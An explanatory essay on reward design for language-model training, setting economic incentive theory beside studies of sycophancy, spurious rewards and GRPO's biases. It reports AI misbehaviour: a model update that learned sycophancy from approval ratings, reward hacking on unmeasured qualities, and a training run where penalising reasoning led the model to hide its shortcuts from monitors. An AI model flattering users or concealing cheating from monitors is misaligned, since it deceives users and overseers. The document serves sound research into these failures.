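OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them.

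## When should performance be left out of the reward altogether?

Sometimes the best weight to put on an evaluator's report is zero, so that the reward doesn't vary with measured performance. Economists have two main arguments for flat pay. Rewarding a worker's report can make it dishonest, and rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. Neither argument depends on workers disliking risk, so both could apply to a trained model.

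### Rewarding agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an ordinary bonus can teach employees to echo their supervisor. A blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, lays out the model in steps:

1. A boss needs to estimate a number X, such as the best value for a design parameter.
2. An employee can investigate and arrive at a finding S. More effort makes S more accurate.
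3. The boss has a rougher estimate, B, and nobody will ever learn the true X.
4. The boss wants to reward careful work but can compare it only with B, so the bonus depends on how close the employee's report is to B.
5. The employee can also spend effort on finding out B.

Without step 5, the bonus works well. Both numbers are estimates of X, so an employee who knows nothing about B can do no better than investigate carefully and report an honest best guess. A hint about the boss's estimate changes this. Suppose X has a variance of 1, and the errors in the employee's finding, the boss's estimate and the hint have variances of 1, 2 and 1. An employee trying to estimate X should put three times as much weight on the finding as on the hint, but one trying to match B should put five times as much weight on the hint as on the finding.

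The boss then combines the report with B. Even a boss who knows exactly how the employee behaves, and corrects for it as well as possible, learns very little:

| What the boss has to work with | Average squared error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| Only the boss's own estimate | 0.67 |
| Also a careful finding, honestly reported | 0.40 |
| Also a careful finding, but the bonus rewards agreement and the employee has a hint | 0.65 |
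| Also a careless finding (error variance of 4), honestly reported for flat pay | 0.57 |

In this example flat pay beats the bonus even though the work is worse. It would remain better until carelessness made the employee's typical error about five times as large as a careful employee's. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the desire to conform is also likely to make decision-making more centralised. The drawback of flat pay is that it gives employees no financial reason to put effort into investigating.

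Sycophancy in language models has a similar structure. When raters can't check an answer, they can only compare it with what they already believe, so answers that agree with them get higher rewards. A user who states an opinion in the prompt gives the model a clear hint about what those beliefs are.

An employee on flat pay may stop trying, whereas a model that gets no reward on some prompts keeps what it learned before and learns nothing new from them. Leaving performance out of the reward therefore loses little on questions where the evaluator knows no more than the model. On questions with a reliable check, such as a proof, the developer would be giving up the best training signal available.

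Overcoming Bias suggests a less drastic remedy than flat pay, in which the boss hides their opinion until the last possible moment. A developer could similarly remove users' opinions from the training prompts, or choose raters who didn't write the prompts. This should work less well for a model than for an employee, because over thousands of comparisons the model gradually learns from the rewards what raters tend to believe, even if no prompt contains a hint.

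The post also describes a version in which the boss pays employees for agreeing with one another. That scheme rewards attention to common opinion, much as training a model on its own majority answer does.

### Work that the evaluator can't see

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' multi-task argument to AI. An answer has several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The model has a limited budget of effort, which in practice means computation or length, and divides it among the qualities. The weight that guides this division is a mixture of the reward and the developer's true goal, which the model has already partly absorbed. If $w_i$ is the true value of quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the reward and $\gamma$ the influence of the reward, then

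$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\gamma r_i + (1-\gamma)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluator measures quality } i\\ (1-\gamma)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The formula describes how the model behaves and doesn't require the model to calculate anything. Wang and Huang prove that whenever some quality goes unmeasured and $\gamma$ is above zero, the resulting division of effort is worse than the best possible one.

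Take two qualities that are equally valuable ($w_1 = w_2 = 1$), of which the evaluator measures only the first ($r_1 = 1$). Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the efforts add up to 1. The model then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. The true value of the answer, the sum of both qualities, is

$$V(\gamma) = \frac{2-\gamma}{\sqrt{1+(1-\gamma)^2}}$$

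| Influence of the reward | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | True value | True value with a badly behaved starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | 0.385 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.400 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 1.016 |

In the fourth column, true value is highest when the reward has no influence, because the model already shares the developer's goal before training and the reward can only pull it away from that goal. In the last column, the starting model gives each quality a weight of only 0.2 and gives something useless, such as padding, a weight of 1. There, the same one-sided reward raises true value from 0.385 to 1.016 because it shifts effort away from the padding.

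The result depends on the fixed budget as much as on the starting behaviour. If the reward also makes the model work harder, for instance by reasoning for longer, the extra effort can outweigh the loss from dividing it poorly. Matching the unrewarded model takes an 11% larger budget at an influence of 0.5 and a 67% larger one at 0.9. Even with a fixed budget, an influence of 0.25 reduces the value by only 1%. The example therefore supports a flat signal only when the model already behaves well and the reward would add almost no effort.

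Wang and Huang point out that the harm is also smaller when qualities improve together, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. The harm disappears if the evaluator measures everything that matters, which they think is possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

Two of their other claims are too strong. They state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the reward gives it less weight than the developer would. In the example, lowering $r_1$ to 0.9 at an influence of 0.5 still leaves 78% of the effort on the measured quality, because the unmeasured one has lost even more weight. They also argue that a single overall score gives feedback on only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the judge is. But a score that added up every quality with the developer's own weights would cause no distortion, because each quality would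 change the score by the right amount.

Their point about AI agents is more convincing. Each new tool can interact with every existing one, so besides checking each tool on its own, an evaluator has up to 45 pairs to check with ten tools and up to 190 with twenty. If evaluation effort only doubles when the number of tools doubles, the evaluator covers a shrinking share of the work.

An evaluator has no influence on a kind of task only if the developer leaves those tasks out of reinforcement learning or gives every answer to a prompt the same reward. Deleting one unreliable criterion from a rubric doesn't remove the evaluator's influence, because GRPO rescales the remaining differences in reward to full strength. The deletion can also make the multi-task problem worse by leaving one more quality unmeasured.

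### Teachers' pay in Pakistan

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared flat pay with performance pay in a randomised trial in more than 230 private schools in Pakistan. In the control schools, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the other two groups, raises ranged from 0 to 10% depending on a teacher's rank within the school. The ranking used the manager's rating in one group and the improvement in pupils' test scores in the other. These two groups had the same distribution of raises and differed only in how performance was measured.

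Compared with flat pay, performance pay raised test scores by 0.086 standard deviations when it was based on manager ratings and by 0.092 when it was based on tests. Scores also rose on questions from international tests and from earlier grades, which teachers had no reason to practice with students. So students probably did learn more under performance pay than under flat pay.

Test-based pay also changed how teachers taught, as the multi-task argument predicts. Time spent on test preparation rose from 0.14 to 0.76 minutes per 20-minute observation. Classrooms became more negative, with more yelling, and lessons became less pupil-centred. On an index of pupils' social and emotional development, schools with test-based pay scored 0.05 standard deviations below those with manager ratings. The clearest difference was that more pupils wanted to change schools.

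This is weaker evidence for flat pay than it may seem, because the difference on the index was significant only at the 10% level, and neither kind of performance pay differed significantly from flat pay on it. The trial best supports using a broader evaluator. Managers could reward anything they noticed, and their ratings produced the same test gains without the side effects. Andrabi and Brown found no sign of favouritism or gender bias in the ratings.

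The benefit depended on the quality of the managers, though. For the worst fifth, Andrabi and Brown couldn't rule out that performance pay had no effect. Managers in these schools observed each teacher's lessons 4.7 times a year on average, compared with 2.5 in the United States, so they had more information than many evaluators do. Where managers set goals more focused on test scores, rating teachers against those goals harmed pupils' social and emotional development.

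### Leaving the reasoning unscored

Some AI developers already leave one part of a model's output out of the reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can read it for signs of cheating. If the reward depended on what the reasoning contains, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks good, so these developers score only the final result. This applies Prendergast's solution to part of the job. The reward on the answer still motivates the work, and nothing directly rewards or punishes an honest account of it.

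A small example shows what a penalty on the reasoning would do. Four answers to a programming task earn 1 if they pass the tests, and the evaluator subtracts 0.5 from any answer whose reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| Answer | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
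| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| Solves the task properly | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Tries to solve it properly and fails | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

The penalty discourages only the admission. The silent shortcut now gets a larger advantage than before, the same as an honest solution.

Google had a case like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. They give it as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what models write there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), it was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while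 features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that caught every admission would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the evaluator could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in admissions. The evidence that the penalty affected the shortcuts themselves is weaker, because they may have become more common for other reasons as training went on, and the comparison covers only how often the reasoning mentioned them.

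Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it is honest. The reasoning in this run omitted some shortcuts before the penalty took effect. The update also reinforces the whole output, so reasoning that leads to a high-scoring answer becomes more common even if it is misleading. A model may also be able to shape its reasoning when a prompt asks it to. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does this unusually well, and that nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

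### Rewards that carry no information

Equal rewards within a group leave a model unchanged. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this by giving every answer a reward of 0, and accuracy didn't change. Random rewards also carry no information, but they still produce updates.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Accuracy rose 24.1 points when only answers that matched a plausible but incorrect answer key earned the reward, and 13.8 points when any answer in the right format did.

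When the reward is random, J is zero and the theory of random errors predicts only drift. Researchers have offered three main explanations for the gains.

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one round of training can raise the probability of each token, or short piece of text, that a model writes. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards are random.

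One of this model's frequent habits, writing Python code as part of its reasoning, was also useful. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting every answer with a sentence that announced the use of Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, so the model already had much of the ability.

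Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blame the algorithm. Under random rewards, two training methods that follow the true average gradient kept accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison isn't conclusive, because a consistent bias adds up over many steps while random updates mostly cancel. Their experiments are more persuasive, since runs without clipping often improved while runs with it could get worse.

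Chance may explain part of the conflict. If random rewards act like genetic drift, a habit found in 65% of answers would end up in all of them in about 65% of runs and disappear in the rest. The average across runs wouldn't change, but if the habit is useful, most runs would improve. Shao and colleagues also found that some runs without clipping improved and others got worse.

The benchmark may be contaminated, meaning that the model has seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards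 changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

A mismatch in prompt format probably also led researchers to underestimate the model's initial accuracy, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). The same experiment produced only marginal gains with the instruction-tuned version. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised results, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. Some of the gain may therefore have come from training the model to do what a better prompt would have achieved.

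Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task, whether or not they have seen it. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, though without clipping its training later broke down. The larger QwQ-32B also improved on hard competition problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on them.

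To explain this, they calculate the damage that random rewards do in a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct ones, and find that its average is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, the damage is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are, so the formula doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The damage also equals the whole signal that a perfect evaluator would have given the correct answers. Low damage therefore means that there was little signal to lose, and it doesn't explain a gain.

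### Evidence from partly trained models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers publish its training stages. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. One version came from the end of general pre-training. The other came from just after the start of the next stage, which uses a more selective mix of data. Mao and colleagues collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards, and then trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each combination:

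| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Accuracy before training | Average gain (points) | Highest final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Nor can contamination, because the problems were new. Mao and colleagues argue that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has acquired but doesn't yet use reliably. In another test, they replaced each question with random tokens. A still later version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never went above 23% without it.

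The highest scores overstate what random rewards do by themselves, because picking the best of 16 or 32 runs by test accuracy uses the correct answers, much as a verifier does when it picks the best of several candidates. The averages are a fairer measure and are far smaller. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and the average run gained 4.5.

None of these accounts predicts that random rewards help models in general. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that smaller models were less likely to gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found little or no benefit for an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which eventually got worse. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that the gains on Qwen models don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

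A developer who distrusts an evaluator shouldn't expect random rewards to be neutral, since they can greatly improve or worsen a model. Giving every response the same reward, or not training on those prompts, is safer. Random rewards are more useful as a baseline, which Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without the random run, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the verifier.

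## What information does each reward design lose?

Most reward designs carry more information about an answer's quality than a random reward but less than a full account would. Information can be lost at two points. The evaluator may know something and not report it truthfully, like the lenient supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, or the training code may discard part of what the evaluator reports, for instance by rounding a score.

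A reward design can lose information by ignoring part of the evaluator's report or by giving the evaluator a reason to misreport, and reducing one loss can increase the other. An evaluator gains nothing by faking a distinction that the reward ignores, so a design that ignores part of every report can deliver more true information than one that uses all of it.

### Counting the loss in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose an answer's quality is poor, fair, good or excellent, each with a probability of one in four. It takes two such questions to identify the level, so an evaluator who sees it holds 2 bits. The amount that reaches the model through a report is

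$$I = H(\text{report}) - H(\text{report} \mid \text{quality}), \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the report is. The second measures how much of that unpredictability comes from the evaluator's mistakes, so it is zero for an evaluator who makes none.

| Report | Bits |
|---|---|
| All four levels | 2 |
| Three levels, with fair and good merged | 1.5 |
| Pass for good or excellent | 1 |
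| Pass for excellent only | 0.81 |
| Pass for good or excellent, wrong 20% of the time each way | 0.28 |
| Flat reward | 0 |

The check in the fifth row is right 80% of the time but loses 72% of the information a perfect pass-or-fail check would carry. A pass-or-fail check also carries little information when nearly all answers get the same result. If 1% of answers pass, even a perfect check carries only 0.08 bits.

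A reward that carries more bits isn't always better. Counting bits treats every distinction as equally valuable, and it covers only a single report, whereas random errors average out over many reports.

### Graded or pass-or-fail rewards

Graded rewards help most when few answers pass, because they still distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. But a graded reward can still reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, describes a search agent that was rewarded for how much its answer overlapped with a reference answer. The scores varied enough within groups of attempts for the agent to learn from them, but it made excessive tool calls and training collapsed, because the overlap score did not reward finding evidence or saving effort.

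A graded reward may add little when the model already succeeds fairly often. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares graded word overlap with exact matching as rewards for a 3-billion-parameter model that uses tools, with everything else unchanged. The model averaged 48.2 on five benchmarks with word overlap and 48.0 with exact matching.

Discarding detail can improve the result. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model earned 1 if nothing in its answer contradicted a set of retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. This binary reward reduced hallucination in Qwen3-4B's long answers by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for a graded factuality score. The paper attributes the difference to graded scorers mistakenly giving partial credit for changes in style. Some of the distinctions the binary reward discarded were probably scoring errors.

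### Why economists recommend coarse evaluations

In economic models, coarse grades can be best even when the evaluator sees quality perfectly. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, studied jobs in which nobody outside the firm can verify performance, and found that the best contract compresses pay. Georgiadis, in *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*, derives a simple version in which the employer both evaluates and pays the worker:

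1. Once the work is done, the employer gains by reporting whichever evaluation costs least. Honest reports are safe only if every report costs the same, so the employer's total outlay must be fixed.
2. If the worker always received the whole outlay, pay would never vary and the worker would have no reason to make an effort. After some evaluations, part of the money must therefore go elsewhere, for instance to a third party. Economists call this money burning.
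3. Burning money is wasteful, so the contract should do it only where the evidence of shirking is strongest, which is after the worst evaluation. All other evaluations lead to the same pay.

Suppose the four quality levels are equally likely if the worker makes an effort, and that effort costs the worker $3. If the worker shirks, the probabilities from poor to excellent are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Shirking raises the chance of a poor evaluation by 15 percentage points, so a $20 penalty for a poor evaluation is just enough to deter it. This contract burns $5 on average. A penalty for both poor and fair evaluations could be smaller, at $15, but it would burn $7.50 on average. In the less wasteful contract, pay depends only on whether the evaluation is poor, which carries 0.81 of the employer's 2 bits of information.

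Qian (2014), in *Three Essays on Subjective Performance Evaluation*, shows that this extreme pooling is a special case. The employer has to set aside the full penalty, so the first contract ties up at least $20 and the second only $15. An employer minimising outlay rather than waste would choose the second, which draws the line in the middle. Under other assumptions, pay under the best contract rises gradually with performance. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, found an error in MacLeod's proof that the worker's own assessment should never affect pay, and gave a counterexample with three possible evaluations.

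A different mechanism produces coarse grades when the evaluator doesn't pay the worker. *Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) models a firm that chooses a rating scale and the pay for each rating, and a manager who rates the worker. The firm can't pay the manager according to the ratings, because the manager would then give whichever rating paid the manager best. The manager benefits when the worker produces more but doesn't pay the worker's wages. The manager therefore wants the strongest possible incentive, and gives the best-paid rating whenever the evidence points to effort and the worst-paid one otherwise.

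In the example above, good and excellent results are more likely with effort, so both get the top rating, and poor and fair results both get the bottom one. On a five-point scale, the manager would leave the middle ratings unused. A two-point scale therefore loses no information, because the manager wouldn't have reported the difference between good and excellent, or between poor and fair, on a longer scale. The Scandinavian company, where about 91% of ratings were a 3 or a 4, fits the model only loosely. In the model, managers give only the best-paid and worst-paid ratings, and 3 and 4 would be those ratings only if pay rose between 3 and 4 and nowhere else on the scale.

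MacLeod's mechanism doesn't carry over to training, because the evaluator doesn't pay for a high reward and there is no payroll to hold fixed. Castro-Pires's carries over better, because raters who want to influence a model also gain by reporting extremes. A fine scale would therefore collect little extra information from them. An answer key or a judge with nothing at stake has no such motive, so a coarser scale helps with these evaluators only if it removes their mistakes.

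### Rankings and contests

A different problem arises when the reviewer is lenient by an unknown amount. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) solves it with a contest. In the paper's model, the reviewer sees how hard each worker tried and cares about both the firm's profit and the workers. If the firm knew exactly how much the reviewer cared about the workers, it could design payments that left the reviewer indifferent between reports, and so with no reason to lie. With two workers, for example, the firm might pay each 0.16 if both tried, and pay a lone hard worker 1.15 if the other shirked. But a reviewer who cared very slightly more or less would prefer one of these sets of payments, and would give the report that led to it whatever the workers had done.

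When the firm doesn't know how lenient the reviewer is, the total payment must not depend on the report, or a generous reviewer would always choose the largest total and a stingy one the smallest. The firm must also restrict how the money is divided, because a reviewer who cares about the workers would rather split it equally. It therefore fixes a set of prizes in advance, and the reviewer decides only who gets which. Letina and colleagues prove that with $n$ risk-averse workers the best set is $n-1$ equal prizes and one of zero.

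The drawback is that someone must get nothing even when everyone did well. In one example with two risk-averse workers, the firm earns about 79% of the profit it could make if it controlled effort directly. This loss shrinks as the number of workers grows, and it disappears if workers don't mind risk. Castro-Pires finds that forced rankings do better than individual ratings when the manager's information is noisy, but worse when the manager is well informed, because a ranking doesn't show how well each worker did.

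A rater who picks the better of two answers is judging a contest with one winner. This protects against leniency in the same way, and the risk of losing isn't a drawback for a model. But if both answers are equally good, the rater has to pick at random. In the four-level example this happens a quarter of the time, so the rater's choice carries, on average, 0.75 of the 4 bits that describe the two answers.

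In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B directly on rubric scores raised a measure of repetitive text from 11.51 to 13.58, while a method that used pairwise rewards lowered it to 7.52. The pairwise comparisons may have helped, but that method also changed the order of the training tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a group average hides

GRPO also compares answers with each other, but it allows ties. For a pair of answers, each with four possible quality levels, subtracting the group average leaves 2.66 of the 4 bits of information, because it preserves the gap between the answers but not whether both were good or both were bad. Dividing the result by the standard deviation leaves 1.56 bits, because only the order and ties survive in a pair. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps also survive.

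With pass-or-fail rewards, a group where every answer passes looks the same to the update as one where every answer fails. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers tie is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.25$ and groups of four, this share is 32%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found 69% when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems. The model's skill varied a lot between problems. In a separate measurement, it never solved 57.5% of them and always solved 22.5%, a split that the average success rate doesn't show.

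They then replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer got +1 and every wrong one −1:

| Method | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Standardised against the group | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% | 85.8% |

So the lost information mattered a great deal in small groups, but doubling the group size recovered most of the gain. The two methods update the model in the same direction on average, and at $p = 0.25$ in groups of four the fixed reference's average update is only 1.4 times as large. Nie and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the fixed method learning from every group. The experiments covered 200 training steps, and results with the fixed reference varied between 64.6% and 90.1% across seeds in groups of four.

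Training with a fixed reference also keeps reinforcing every answer, including the bad ones, if the evaluator becomes so lenient that everything passes. GRPO stops learning in that case because every answer's reward equals the group average.

The group average distorts credit as well. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that in groups with both correct and wrong answers, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts are penalized too little. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.9. In a mixed group of eight it gets about 0.79 on average, because the correct answer raises the group average that is subtracted from its reward.

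Averaged over all groups, including tied ones, the update without the division is seven-eighths of the correct size for every prompt, hard or easy, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. If the training code replaces tied groups with new ones, very hard and very easy prompts get more influence.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect and magnifies rare successes. Under the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when groups are large, raising the success rate by one percentage point counts five times as much on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. In groups of eight the ratio is only about 1.4, because in most groups on the hard problem every answer gets the same reward. Without the division, a one-point improvement counts the same on every problem.

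The division can also spoil a model's probability estimates. Suppose a model forecasts an event that happens with probability $p$, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A slightly higher forecast than the current $q$ gains $1/q$ per unit if the event happens and loses $1/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The average push is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when the forecast is honest ($q = p$). All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. The average push becomes $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which doesn't depend on $q$. A forecast for an event with a 60% chance then keeps rising toward certainty.

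*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) confirms this in experiments. GRPO produced highly overconfident forecasts, while two methods without the division produced well-calibrated ones. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, keeps the group average but drops the division. It also shows that with other scoring rules or more than two outcomes, the distortion may flatten the forecast instead.

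### Several raters, several criteria

Taking the median of raters' scores discards how much they disagreed. Suppose three independent raters each give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict 20% of the time. Their three votes together carry 0.59 bits about the correct verdict, and the majority verdict, which is the median of the votes, carries 0.52. The difference comes from knowing whether the vote was unanimous. For a single score, this loss is small compared with the benefit of limiting what one exaggerating rater can do. When raters judge whole answers, a rule that prevents every profitable lie can sacrifice far more, and in the worst case with $k$ raters it achieves only $1/k$ of the best total satisfaction.

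Adding up the items on a checklist loses information. Three independent yes-or-no criteria that are each met half the time carry 3 bits, but the number met carries only 1.81 bits, because the total doesn't show which criteria were met. The loss may be worth accepting if judges answer narrow questions more reliably than broad ones.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests this with 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, a language model read several answers of varying quality and wrote a weighted list of the ways an answer could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scored two new answers from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, they included its result in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps on any single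 item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

They compared this judge with two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge working without a checklist. The first two columns show how often each evaluator picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test of evaluators. The others show the trained model's results on three tests of instruction following and one of general requests:

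| Evaluator | Hard chat pairs | Safety pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | – | – | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

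The checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork in every category reported for both, yet only training with the checklist judge improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study. The fifth benchmark, Arena-Hard, also tests general requests, and Skywork did slightly better there too.

The choice of tests explains part of the puzzle. The checklist judge was weakest on safety, which none of the five benchmarks cover. Training with Skywork worked better on general requests. Checklists do seem to help with instruction following, because the same judge without a checklist made the model worse on all three tests.

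Examples from the study suggest why. When asked for a sentence with the word "dense", the model wrote two good ones, which Skywork scored 33.1 and 8.0. The checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6, so the filter would probably have removed this pair. The judge without a checklist missed a real difference in quality, giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled one. Skywork's scores were more detailed, but some of the detail was unrelated to quality.

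A checklist reward misses any quality the list omits. In early runs, the model wrote overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete rubrics lowered results gradually, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

### Flat rewards with the reports kept

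With a flat reward, the developer can still collect every report and use it to monitor the model, as some developers do with written reasoning. The reports tend to stay more accurate because less depends on them, but acting on them brings back a little pressure to misreport. Choosing the best of 30 saved versions of a model uses at most about 4.9 bits of information from the monitor, while a training run that scores 100,000 answers as pass or fail can use up to 100,000 bits.

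The bits in this table are for two answers with four equally likely quality levels and an evaluator who makes no mistakes:

| Design | Bits (out of 4) | Keeps | Discards | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scores, fixed reference | 4 | Everything reported | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three-level scale | 3 | Large differences | The gap between fair and good | Unreliable fine distinctions |
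| Pass or fail, fixed reference | 2 | Which side of the line | Distance from the line | Partial credit for superficial changes |
| Fine scores minus the group average | 2.66 | Gaps between answers | Whether the group was good or bad | Leniency shared by the group |
| Fine scores, standardised | 1.56 | Order, and relative gaps in larger groups | Also the size of the gaps | Shared leniency and uniform compression |
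| Ranking or contest without ties | 0.75 | Order | Level, gaps and ties | Leniency of unknown size |
| Median of several raters | Depends on the raters | The middle opinion | Spread and strength of opinion | Exaggeration by one rater |
| Checklist total | Depends on the items | Weighted share of criteria met | Which criteria failed | Vague overall impressions |
| Flat reward, reports kept | 0 in training | Everything, for monitoring | The whole training signal | Training the model to influence the reports |

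## Can evaluators be paid or trained to report truthfully?

Reward design can limit the harm from false reports. Developers can also pay a human evaluator, or train a model evaluator, so that careful, honest reporting is the evaluator's best choice. Every method except a flat wage needs some information that the evaluator doesn't control, such as an answer key, a second opinion or a planted mistake. These methods tend to fail when the evaluator finds an easy way to predict that information.

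### Flat wages

Raters on a flat wage earn the same whatever they report, so they have no financial reason to lie. In Kusterer and Sliwka's rating experiment, supervisors were accurate on average when their ratings affected nobody's pay, including their own.

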